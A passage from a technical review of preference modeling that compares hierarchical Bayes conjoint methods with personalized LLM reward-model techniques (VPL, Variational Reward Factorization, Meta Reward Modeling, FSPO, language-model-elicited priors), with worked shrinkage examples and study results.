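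$$R=\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid\beta_i')\,N(\beta_i'\mid\mu,\Sigma)}{P(\text{answers}\mid\beta_i)\,N(\beta_i\mid\mu,\Sigma)}$$
If $R$ is at least 1, the program accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with probability $R$ and keeps the old value the rest of the time.

The first two steps use Gibbs sampling, which draws one group of unknowns while holding the others fixed. The third uses Metropolis–Hastings because a computer cannot directly sample from a logit probability multiplied by a normal density.

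Suppose the current population prior for the weight on sources has mean 0.5 and variance 1, Ben's current value is 1.0, and the program proposes 1.4. His five answers are 1.59 times as probable at the new value, but the new value is only 0.76 times as probable under the prior. The product is 1.20, so the program accepts. If it later proposed going back from 1.4 to 1.0, it would accept with probability $1/1.20=0.83$. This rule makes the program visit each value in proportion to its probability given the data.

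After several thousand rounds, the analyst discards the early ones, which still depend on the starting guesses. The average of a person's remaining draws is that person's estimate, and the spread of those draws shows how uncertain the estimate is. For someone who arrives after the survey, the analyst can keep $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ fixed and run only the third step, which takes little computation.

### Shrinkage

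For a single weight, a short formula shows what the loop does. Let $b$ be the estimate from the person's own answers alone, $V$ the variance of its error, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the weight across people. The best combination is

$$\hat\beta=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}\,(b-\mu)$$

Suppose $\mu=0.5$, $\tau^2=1$ and Ben's answers alone give an estimate of 2.0. If $V=3$, the fraction is 0.25 and the combined estimate is 0.875, much closer to the population mean than to 2.0. Four times as many answers would reduce $V$ to 0.75. If those answers alone still gave 2.0, the fraction would be 0.57 and the combined estimate about 1.36.

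The formula is exact when the errors are normal, which is a reasonable assumption for ratings. It is only approximate for choices, and it can't handle an infinite $b$. Hierarchical Bayes avoids the problem by using the answers themselves. With the same prior, the most probable weight is 1.45 after five sourced choices in a row and 2.31 after twenty.

Shrinkage biases each person's estimate toward the population mean but lowers the average error across people. With $V=3$, an estimate from one person's answers alone has an expected squared error of 3. Using the population mean for everyone, with no personalization, gives an error of $\tau^2=1$. The shrinkage estimate, which combines the two, has an error of $\tau^2V/(\tau^2+V)=0.75$.

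How much personalization can help therefore depends on $\tau^2$ as well as on the number of answers. If $\tau^2$ were 0.05, even the larger set of answers would remove only 6 percent of the squared error left by the population mean. A small $\tau^2$ is one possible explanation for why Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal deviations on PRISM and Community Alignment. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the population variance from the data, so if people hardly differ along a feature, it shrinks their individual estimates almost completely to the population mean without the analyst having to decide this in advance.

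### What the covariance adds

With more than one weight, an answer about one feature can also inform the estimate of another. Suppose people who value sources tend to care less about warmth. The weights on sources and warmth each have variance 1 across people, and their covariance is −0.6. The average weight on warmth is 1.0. Ben has answered questions about sources, with $b=2.0$ and $V=0.75$, but none about warmth. His estimated weight on warmth is

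$$1.0+\frac{-0.6}{1+0.75}\,(2.0-0.5)\approx 0.49$$

The estimated taste for warmth has fallen to half the population average without any question about warmth. This is how a dozen choices can inform 23 part-worths, as in the credit card survey described earlier. The drawback is that a covariance matrix for 23 part-worths has 276 separate entries, and only a large group of earlier respondents can provide enough data to estimate them. A matrix for eight reward features would have 36.

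### How well it works in conjoint studies

Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested the method by randomly deleting ratings from a survey in which people had rated a full set of profiles. Hierarchical Bayes still recovered individual part-worths when too few ratings remained to compute separate least-squares estimates. They also calculated how to spend a fixed budget when everyone sees the same profiles. If people differ a lot relative to the noise in their answers, it is better to survey more people and ask each of them less. The bound from Barreto and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The budget calculation assumes that people answer equally carefully in long and short surveys. If they get careless in long ones, the case for short surveys is stronger.

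Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, compared hierarchical Bayes mainly with a finite mixture model, using simulated consumers whose true part-worths are known. A finite mixture model assumes a few types of consumer, each with a single set of part-worths. It estimates an individual's part-worths as an average of the types' part-worths, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each type. Each dataset had 150 consumers rating 18 or 27 profiles built from six attributes with three levels each. The consumers came from one, two or three groups, with some variation inside each group. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the estimated part-worths.

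| Method | One group | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Finite mixture | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| One model for everyone | 0.27 | 1.04 | 1.23 |
| Separate model for each person | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The figures for hierarchical Bayes come from a version whose population distribution has fatter tails than a normal distribution. A version with a normal distribution did about equally well.

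When the consumers formed one group, a single model for everyone was more accurate than separate models, as expected from the shrinkage arithmetic when people differ little. The separate models also overfitted. In the noisiest datasets, preferences accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in ratings, but the separate models explained 81 percent, compared with 68 percent for hierarchical Bayes.

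Of the two best methods, hierarchical Bayes was slightly more accurate when noise made up 5 percent of the variance in ratings, but at 35 percent its error rose to 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the finite mixture. Andrews and colleagues could not explain the reversal. It is a reason for caution about using hierarchical Bayes on comparisons of chatbot responses, which are noisy and carry less information than ratings.

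An analyst can also get shrinkage without sampling. Taking the negative logarithm of the posterior, with $\Sigma$ held fixed, gives a penalized fit:

$$\min_{\mu,\,\beta_1,\dots,\beta_N}\ \sum_i\Big[-\sum_t\log P(y_{it}\mid\beta_i)+\tfrac12(\beta_i-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\beta_i-\mu)\Big]$$

The first term measures how badly the part-worths fit person $i$'s choices, and the second measures how far they are from the population mean. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* (Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia, 2007) develops a method of this kind for both ratings and choices. Like hierarchical Bayes, it shrinks individual part-worths toward a population mean. But the amount of shrinkage in hierarchical Bayes depends partly on third-level settings that the analyst picks, such as $\nu$ and $\Psi$. The loss function in the 2007 method has no such settings,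 so the two methods differ in both shrinkage and accuracy.

The effect of those settings depends on how many questions each person answers. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, ran choice surveys with about 300 people each, then simulated similar respondents to check the estimates under four versions of the priors. The version made little difference to the accuracy of the part-worths, except that an uninformative prior did clearly worse. Such a prior allows people to differ without limit, so it hardly shrinks anyone's estimates toward the population average, though an analyst might choose it in the hope that the data alone will determine the results.

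A later paper, *An Affine-Subspace Shrinkage Approach to Choice-Based Conjoint Estimation*, pulls each person's part-worths toward a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface instead of a single point, and finds that surface during estimation. This is close to what reward modelers do. LoRe's learned features also place users on a low-dimensional surface, but allow no departure from it.

### When the majority drowns out a minority

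A single normal distribution has one peak. If a population contains a small group with unusual tastes, the peak will be near the majority's tastes, and shrinkage pulls everyone's estimates toward it.

Suppose 90 percent of users have weights on sources around 1, and the other 10 percent find citations irritating and have weights around −2. Within each group the variance is 0.25. The normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 1.06. Consider a user from the minority whose own answers correctly suggest −2. A mixture of two normals, one for each group, treats this user quite differently once there are enough answers:

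| Variance of the user's own estimate | Estimate with one normal | Estimate with two normals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 0.75 | −0.88 | −1.80 |

With few answers, neither prior helps much. The mixture prior still puts the chance that the user belongs to the majority and answered atypically at 69 percent. With four times as many answers, it puts the chance that the user belongs to the minority at 91 percent and shrinks the user's estimate toward −2, while the single normal prior still pulls the estimate toward 0.7.

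Simulations by Andrews and colleagues suggest that the average damage is modest. When the groups were far apart, hierarchical Bayes had an error of 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the finite mixture, and both were much more accurate than separate models. But the smallest simulated group made up a quarter of the consumers. Errors could be larger for a group of 5 or 10 percent, and they would barely affect the average over everyone.

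Conjoint researchers have been able to use mixtures of normals for years. *Semi-Parametric Hierarchical Bayes Estimates of New Yorkers' Willingness to Pay* (2019) describes the version in which every component has its own mean and covariance, so people can differ within a group as well as between groups. Most studies use just two components, because each additional one adds a full set of means and covariances to estimate. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen et al., 2017) proposed a machine learning method for the same kind of population. Researchers still have no consensus on how to model differences in taste, as *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012) noted before testing five models on ten datasets.

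### Constraints and penalties in reward models

LoRe requires a user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, which acts as a prior that rules out all other weights. Consistent answers like Ben's therefore push his weights to a corner of the permitted region instead of to infinity. But the rule treats all permitted weights as equally plausible, so it doesn't pull a user with few answers toward the typical user. It also keeps every user's reward within the range spanned by the learned features. Finite mixtures restrict individuals in the same way, and Andrews and colleagues measured the effect. The true part-worths covered an average range of 3.24, compared with 2.91 for hierarchical Bayes estimates and only 2.00 for finite mixture estimates.

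Another common method, an L2 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and Toubia and colleagues describe its use in conjoint analysis to stabilize individual estimates. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with a mean of zero and the same variance for every weight. If the average weights are not zero, it shrinks each person's estimates toward zero instead of toward the average. With $V=3$ and $\tau^2=1$, Ben's estimate would be 0.5 instead of 0.875, as though the typical user did not care about sources.

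The penalty in Reward Basis Decomposition is closer to hierarchical Bayes, because it shrinks each user's weights toward an estimated population mean. But the developer sets the strength of the shrinkage, and the method does not estimate how much the weight on each feature varies between people or how the weights are correlated across people.

### Variational encoders

The methods so far return a single set of weights for each user, whereas Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, returns a distribution over a vector that describes the user. A neural network called an encoder computes the distribution's mean and variance from the user's comparisons. The reward model takes the vector as an extra input. Training balances predicting the user's choices against keeping the user's distribution close to a prior.

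Models of this type usually have a standard normal prior, with mean zero and variance one in every direction. This is less restrictive than an L2 penalty on the weights, because training can make a vector of zeros represent the typical user in the reward model. If the weights are $w=\mu+Lz$ and $z$ is standard normal, then $w$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $LL^\top$, so a model that learns $\mu$ and $L$ has learned a full normal prior.

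When data are sparse and each user's comparisons contain little usable information, the encoder can do well in training by outputting the prior for every user, which eliminates personalization. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites this problem, called posterior collapse, as VPL's weakness.

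Their own method, Variational Reward Factorization, works in four steps.

1. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution over a space of preferences.
2. The method multiplies these distributions together. The resulting mean is an average in which each comparison counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance, and the resulting variance falls with every comparison added. Two comparisons that suggest 2 with variance 1 and 0 with variance 3 combine to 1.5 with variance 0.75.
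3. The space also contains $K$ shared normal distributions, one for each reward feature. The user's weight on a feature is larger the closer the user's distribution lies to that feature's distribution, taking both location and spread into account.
4. During training, a penalty keeps users close to a prior that is an equal mixture of the $K$ shared distributions.

The last step amounts to a mixture-of-normals population prior, much like the remedy for minorities in conjoint analysis. Each component has its own mean and variances but no covariances, although differences between the component means can make preferences vary together across the population.

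Lee and colleagues also tested what the mixture contributes by replacing it with a standard normal. On new users, accuracy fell from 95.1 to 91.4 percent on PersonalLLM's simulated users and from 61.6 to 60.3 percent on PRISM. A pooled model scored 60.2 percent on PRISM, so nearly all of the method's advantage over pooling there came from the better prior. On both datasets, removing the penalty did less harm than using the standard normal, which suggests that a poor prior can be worse than none. However, the PRISM differences are small, and the results had a spread of 0.5 to 0.9 points across five runs.

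The method also makes less overconfident predictions. Its loss function moves a predicted probability toward 50 percent when some of the features that matter to a user favor one response and some favor the other. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual choice frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. Hierarchical Bayes gets a similar effect by averaging predictions over all of a person's draws.

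### Learned starting points

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which gives every new user the same starting weights $w_0$ and then adjusts them with one step of gradient descent on the user's comparisons. To find $w_0$, they split each training user's comparisons in two, take the step using the first part, and measure the error on the second. They then change $w_0$ and the shared reward features to reduce that error across users. The resulting $w_0$ is the starting point that gives the lowest error after one step, which need not be the average of the users' weights.

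Stopping after one step is a form of shrinkage. Near its minimum, a user's loss for one weight is roughly $(w-b)^2/2V$, so a step of size $\alpha$ from $w_0$ leads to

$$w=w_0+\frac{\alpha}{V}(b-w_0)$$

When $V$ is large, the shrinkage fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$ is close to $\tau^2/V$, so the step size acts as the population variance. The developer chooses a single step size for all the weights. Cai and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step. If Adam starts afresh for each user, its first step is nearly the same size however many answers the user gave, so the method loses the useful property of relying more on longer records.

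The table shows their results on new PRISM users beside those of Lee and colleagues. The two rows are not comparable because the methods start from different language models.

| Method | Pooled model | Personal model with a weaker prior | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.2% | 63.1% (no learned starting point) | 64.9% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 60.2% | 60.3% (standard normal prior) | 61.6% |

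With the weaker prior, the personal model scored below the pooled one in the first case and about the same in the second. Both full methods scored above the pooled model, while VPL, which both groups also tested, scored slightly below it each time. The weaker versions in the table still personalize, so they do not show how much of the final gain comes from individual weights and how much from better features for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues separated the two by switching off the individual part.

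Cai and colleagues also tried to protect users with unusual tastes by giving more weight in training to those the model predicts worst. This raised accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of new users from 37.2 to 37.9 percent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. With only a few test comparisons per person, some users will score badly by chance and end up in the worst tenth, so accuracy below 50 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the model has these users' tastes backwards.

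### Letting the network do the inference

A language model can also adapt to a user from past comparisons in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. Each training example contains several comparisons from one user followed by a new one to predict. Over many users the model learns which tastes go together, so the population prior is stored in the network's parameters, and its mean and covariance can't be read from them directly. The number of comparisons limits what the model can learn about any one user, since ten two-way choices can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user.

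The prior can only be as good as the users it comes from. Singh and colleagues used synthetic users, with over a million preferences generated by language models. They found that these users had to be varied and consistent for the training to carry over to people. The personalized model's responses beat unpersonalized ones 70 percent of the time in a study with real users and 87 percent of the time with synthetic users.

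Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that this kind of adaptation can stay wrong no matter how many comparisons a user supplies. Their proof concerns a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention. The transformer averages the user's past choices, each multiplied by the difference in features between the two responses, and applies a fixed linear transformation to get the weights. If there is one feature and it always differs by 1, a user with weight $\theta$ produces an average of $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 3. A linear rule that correctly estimates the weight of 1 therefore estimates the weight of 3 as 1.96.

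Sun and colleagues conclude that two-way choices are insufficient even for expressive transformers, and they add response times to the input. Their conclusion goes further than their proof, as the example shows. Each weight produces a different average, so a rule that inverted the curve would recover both users' weights exactly, and an ordinary logit fit does so given enough varied answers. The bias comes from the linear rule, and a deeper network could in principle learn the curve, though training is not guaranteed to produce such a network.

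### Which methods estimate a population

| Method | Population mean | How people vary around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes | Estimated | Full covariance, estimated |
| LoRe | None | Hard limits on the weights |
| L2 penalty | Fixed at zero | One variance, set by the developer |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Estimated | Strength of shrinkage set by the developer |
| VPL | Implicit in the network | Implicit in the network |
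| Variational Reward Factorization | One per component, learned | Variances within components, learned |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Learned starting point | Step size set by the developer |
| FSPO | Implicit in the network | Implicit in the network |

Cai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues each compared their method with a pooled model and several personalized ones, including VPL, PAL and LoRe. Neither included hierarchical Bayes, which would be an easy baseline to add. A developer could take the features from an existing model, estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the training users, and run the third step of the loop for each new user. With eight features, the prior would have 8 means and 36 variances and covariances. Without this comparison, it is hard to know whether the encoders and learned starting points improve on hierarchical Bayes or mainly recover the benefit of a sensible population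 prior.

The nearest evidence comes from ordinary choice surveys. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared two ways of using past choices on seven datasets covering products such as cars, beer and credit cards. The first method put the choices in a language model's prompt and asked for a prediction. The second took a prior for a logit model from a language model and used the choices to update it by the Bayesian rule described above. The prompting method was never significantly better than the updating method, and on some datasets it was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

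## Priors for a new user when no population data exist

Hierarchical Bayes requires data from earlier users who answered comparable questions, which a developer launching a new kind of assistant doesn't have. The usual fallback is an uninformed prior, a normal distribution centered on zero for every weight, under which Ana is equally likely to want sources or to dislike them. The developer can form a better prior by asking Ana about her preferences, guessing them from her personal characteristics, or having a language model guess them.

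### Asking people what matters to them

The self-explicated method needs no data from other people. Respondents rate how desirable each level of an attribute is and how important the attribute is, and the researcher multiplies the two ratings to get a part-worth.

*Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences* (Srinivasan and Netzer, 2007) describes problems with the usual questions about attribute importance. When people rate attributes one by one, they can easily call all of them important. Asking them to divide a fixed number of points among the attributes forces trade-offs, but people struggle to do this with a dozen attributes at once.

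Their own method has respondents rank the attributes and then divide points between two at a time. Suppose Ana splits 100 points 60–40 between sources and warmth, and 67–33 between warmth and saving 100 words. Sources are then 1.5 times as important to her as warmth, and warmth is twice as important as saving 100 words, so sources should be three times as important as saving 100 words. If the program also asks her to compare sources with saving 100 words, any mismatch with that ratio shows how reliable her answers are. The method picks the pairs that should be most informative for each person and, unlike older self-explicated methods, provides standard errors for the importances.

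In a study of digital cameras with 12 attributes, adaptive self-explication predicted people's top choices 35 to 52 percent more often than three other methods: Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, another adaptive conjoint method and the traditional self-explicated approach. These are relative gains, so if another method were right 40 percent of the time, adaptive self-explication would be right 54 to 61 percent of the time. The published version, *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011), adds a study of laptops with 14 attributes and again finds a substantial advantage. These results are hard to reconcile with the premise that people cannot report how much they care about each attribute. One explanation is that comparing whole products on a dozen attributes is also difficult, while splitting points between two attributes is fairly easy.

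Vaguer questions do worse. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* finds, in data from over 13,000 participants, that people's descriptions of their own economic preferences correlate only weakly with their choices when money is at stake, even after allowing for response noise. A settings question such as "Do you like concise answers?" is more like those descriptions than like Ana's point-splitting.

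Even good answers to direct questions give only the ratios between weights, so the developer still needs some actual choices to set the scale. Weights of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5 for sources, warmth and length have the same ratios as 3, 2 and −1, but the first set predicts that Ana picks the short, warm answer about ibuprofen 62 percent of the time and the second predicts 73 percent.

### Letting the prior depend on the person

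Hierarchical Bayes can also shrink an estimate toward people who resemble the respondent. The analyst replaces the single population mean with a regression:

$$\beta_i=\Theta^\top z_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\Sigma)$$

Here $z_i$ lists person $i$'s characteristics, called covariates, and $\Theta$ describes how the average part-worths change with them. If men and women have different average part-worths, a woman's estimates shrink toward the average for women.

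Orme and Howell (2009), in *Application of Covariates Within Sawtooth Software's CBC/HB Program*, used expected spending on the next computer, measured on a five-step scale, as a covariate for 326 managers who buy computers for their organizations. Each manager had answered eight choice questions. The average part-worth of a premium brand was 1.89 for managers with average expected spending, and it rose by 0.87 for each step above that average. Orme and Howell then held out each question in turn and predicted its answer from the other seven.

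| Covariates | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65.8% |
| Expected spending | 66.4% |
| All five available | 64.5% |

The gain from a well-chosen covariate is about half a percentage point, on a single dataset. Each covariate adds a coefficient for each of the 16 part-worths, which may be why using all five covariates did worse. Orme and Howell cite a 2001 study by Sentis and Li that ran hierarchical Bayes separately within segments of respondents and found no improvement across seven datasets. In Orme and Howell's experience, demographics often correlate weakly with choices, and facts closer to the purchase, such as a budget or a past choice, work better.

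*The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby, 1996) used a model that included demographics to estimate how much a store would earn by tailoring coupons to households. Knowing a single purchase by each household raised estimated net coupon revenue to 50 percent above that from giving everyone the same coupon.

Covariates do not solve the new developer's problem, because $\Theta$ also has to come from earlier respondents. A language model might be able to supply both the average weights and how they vary with the person, since its training text contains a lot about what people like.

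### Priors from a language model

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, ask a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a linear model. They repeat the request with 100 rewordings of the task and combine the answers into a mixture of normals:

$$p(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{100}\pi_k\,N(\theta\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight on the answer to wording $k$. They tested the method mainly on medical predictions. One model used home sensors to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia, and with this prior it reached good accuracy over six months earlier in the study than with an uninformed one.

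A logit coefficient is an awkward thing to ask for, because utility has no natural units. In Agentic-Priors, Arcanjo and colleagues ask for trade-offs instead. For a survey of Swiss travelers, the prompt describes one person, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. It asks how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much extra she would pay for a train or a car over Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed line, if time and cost were equal. A formula turns each amount $a_k$ into a prior mean:

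$$\mu_k=\delta_k\,c\,\frac{a_k}{u_k}\cdot\frac{s_k}{s_{\text{cost}}}$$

The divisor $u_k$ converts units, such as hours to minutes, and $\delta_k$ is −1 for things people pay to avoid and +1 otherwise. $s_k$ and $s_{\text{cost}}$ are the standard deviations of attribute $k$ and cost across the options in the survey. Suppose the model outputs 30 francs an hour, and the standard deviations are 60 minutes for travel time and 50 francs for cost. The mean for time is then $-(30/60)\times(60/50)=-0.6$ when $c=1$. The mean for cost is always $-c$.

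Arcanjo and colleagues take the ratios from the language model and fix the scale themselves by setting $c$ to 1 for everyone. The prior is a normal distribution around these means, with a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient and no correlations. The method then updates the prior by Bayes' rule as the user makes choices.

They tested this on seven datasets, with 100 test users from each. All are surveys of hypothetical choices except the London one, which records real trips. The language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly before the method had seen any of the user's choices. The hierarchical Bayes predictions use data from everyone outside the test group, along with the same personal details.

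| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors, task only | Agentic-Priors with personal details | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 69.3 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5 | 41.1 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
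| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

When given personal details, Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains slightly overstate the benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing on the two travel datasets. On Swiss travel, random guessing would get 35 percent, and the gain over that is about 27 points, compared with 37 over the uninformed prior.

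The accuracy advantage over the uninformed prior also disappeared after one observed choice on London trips, electric cars and beer. On Swiss travel, US cars and credit cards, an advantage of 2 to 4 points remained at the end.

Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on London trips, electric cars and beer, and significantly less accurate on Swiss travel. Arcanjo and colleagues followed AutoElicit's original code and did not ask the model for intercepts, which represent a person's basic preference for driving over walking, or for buying no beer. This omission put AutoElicit at a disadvantage in some of these tests and probably explains part of its poor accuracy on London trips and beer.

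Asking the language model to predict choices directly, with the personal details in its prompt, was less accurate than Agentic-Priors on six datasets, and the difference was significant for London trips and credit cards. Capstick and colleagues also found that their priors worked better than direct prediction. They inferred the coefficients implied by a model's direct predictions and found that the model did not consistently update them as Bayes' rule requires.

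Adding personal details to the task description raised accuracy by 15 points on London trips, where the details included whether someone had a driving license, a household car or a free transit pass. It also helped on Swiss travel and beer, but on the other four datasets the task description alone gave slightly higher accuracy.

### Overconfident ranges

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each amount, hoping to use it as the width of the prior. They had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the method learned from choices as fast as it did with a standard deviation of 1.

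In the earlier example, the shrinkage formula gave Ben's own answers a weight of 0.25. A standard deviation 16 times too small would cut the population variance from 1 to 1/256 and that weight to about 0.001, so his answers would hardly count. On the Swiss travel data, the stated ranges led to worse predictions, as measured by log-loss. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the option the user chose, and it is lower for better predictions. After six choices, log-loss had fallen from 0.853 to 0.624 with the standard deviation of 1, but only from 0.883 to 0.842 with the stated ranges.

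Asking a language model eight times and using the spread of its answers failed in the same way. That spread comes from variation in wording and sampling, and has little to do with how much people differ. AutoElicit relies on stated standard deviations. Before any choices were observed, its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets, though it was more accurate on five. Developers can use a language model's best guess but should set the prior's width themselves.

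### What the prior is worth in surveyed users

A developer could also survey a few people. To compare the two options, Arcanjo and colleagues fitted hierarchical Bayes models to random groups of users, starting with groups of two, and found the group size at which these models began to outperform the language model's prior.

| Dataset | Users needed, by log-loss | Users needed, by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
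| Swiss travel | 10 | 6 |
| London trips | 18 | under 6 |
| Cars, US | 7 | under 2 |
| Cars, China | 6 | 3 |
| Electric or gasoline car | 18 | under 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |

The prior predicts about as well as hierarchical Bayes fitted to roughly 6 to 40 surveyed users when measured by log-loss, and to about 6 or fewer when measured by accuracy, except on beer. These figures somewhat overstate the prior's value. On Chinese cars, it had a worse log-loss than the uninformed prior but still matched hierarchical Bayes fitted to six users, because hierarchical Bayes is badly overconfident when fitted to so few people. Without personal details, the prior matched about as many users in log-loss on five datasets, but fewer on Swiss travel (6) and beer (22).

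Arcanjo and colleagues swapped parts of the two priors to find the weakness in the language model's prior. Before the user had made any choices, replacing its covariance with the one from hierarchical Bayes changed accuracy by at most two points, so the remaining gap comes from the means. Once the user had made some choices, the hierarchical Bayes covariance made learning faster on six of the seven datasets. With 25 or more surveyed users, the survey's means gave a log-loss as good as or better than the language model's on every dataset.

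### Reward features without names

All seven datasets have named attributes. A language model can guess what a commuter would pay to save an hour because people write about commuting and money. It has no comparable basis for guessing Ana's weight on the unnamed third feature in LoRe.

A developer would need to describe such features before getting a prior for them. One way is to show a language model responses that score high and low on a feature, ask what distinguishes them, and check whether the description predicts the scores of new responses. The developer must fix the features first, because recombining them later would make the descriptions wrong. Some features may have no short description. The closest example is the credit card data, where the language model rated each level from −100 to 100 without the actual rates and fees, which the public version hides. But a label like "low annual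 fee" still indicates which level most people prefer.

The trade-offs also need a common unit, and length could serve as one, as money does in conjoint analysis. For example, Ana would accept 300 extra words to get sources, and Ben would accept 500. But almost everyone prefers to pay less money, whereas some users like long answers. For them the unit has the wrong sign, because extra words are a benefit. Ratings avoid this problem, but the developer has to choose the scale.

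A language model can also play the user and answer comparisons, which requires no names. The developer fits weights to those answers and uses them as the prior mean. The evidence for this method is discouraging. GPT-4o predicted individual PRISM participants poorly, and Arcanjo and colleagues cite work in which synthetic preferences slowed learning when they did not match real ones.

A developer who has learned features has less need for a language model's prior, because the features come from training users, who usually provide population data too. Eldagla and colleagues used 140 people in their test on new users, far more than the 6 to 40 that the language model's prior was worth. Such a prior would be more useful for features named in advance, like FaRM's 20, which need no training users. It might also help when a developer applies learned features to a population unlike the one that produced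 them.

### Do demographics predict preferences over responses?

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants that converts a shared reward model's score into that person's ratings. The slope shows how strongly the person's ratings respond to the score, and the offset shows how generous the person is overall. Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the slope or the offset. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8 percent of the variance in the offset.

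This is evidence about how people use a rating scale. The offset adds the same amount to the scores of both responses in a comparison, so it cancels, and a positive slope never changes which response scores higher. Demographics could still predict which response someone prefers.

If demographics explained an equally small share of the variation in a user weight, knowing them would cut the expected squared error for a new user in the shrinkage example only from 1 to 0.982, while a few answers from the user would cut it to 0.75. One could test their value directly by including demographics in $z_i$, fitting the weights on reward features to PRISM, and comparing predictions of held-out choices with and without demographics. The gain would probably be small with the features that Eldagla and colleagues used, because demographics can only explain differences between users' weights, and accounting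 for those differences did not improve predictions in their study.

A user's past writing may be more informative. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) used language models to predict people's product preferences from their past Reddit posts, with 88 percent accuracy.

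## Choosing questions adaptively in conjoint surveys

How much a person's answers add to the prior depends on the questions. Nearly everyone prefers a good, cheap camera to a poor, expensive one, so asking about that pair wastes one of the dozen or so questions a respondent will put up with. Conjoint researchers can calculate how much they are likely to learn from a question, and choose the next one while the respondent waits.

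### The information in one comparison

Let $d=x_A-x_B$ be the difference in attributes between two options, and $\beta$ the person's part-worths. Under the logit model the person picks A with probability $p=\sigma(d\cdot\beta)$. With $y=1$ if the person picks A and $y=0$ otherwise, the log-likelihood of the answer is

$$\ell=y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Its slope with respect to $\beta$ is $(y-p)\,d$. Differentiating again and reversing the sign gives the curvature, which statisticians call the information:

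$$I=p(1-p)\,dd^\top$$

When the log-likelihood curves sharply around its peak, few values of $\beta$ remain plausible. The formula for the information does not depend on the answer $y$, so a researcher with a rough guess at $\beta$ can calculate the information before asking the question. The total information is the sum of the information from each question, plus $\Sigma^{-1}$ from a normal prior with covariance $\Sigma$. The inverse of this total approximates the posterior covariance of $\beta$.

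The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and 0.09 when $p=0.9$. With the same attribute differences, a question with an even split therefore gives nearly three times as much information as one with a 90–10 split. This is the argument for choice balance, or asking questions whose options the person is about equally likely to choose.

The factor $dd^\top$ depends on how the options differ. In the ibuprofen example, response A is 200 words longer than B, plain instead of warm, and cites sources, so $d=(2,-1,1)$. If Ana's weights on warmth and sources both rose by the same amount, A and B would gain equally and the probability that she chooses A would stay the same, so her answer gives no information about such a change. Each comparison measures one combination of weights, so a survey has to vary the combinations.

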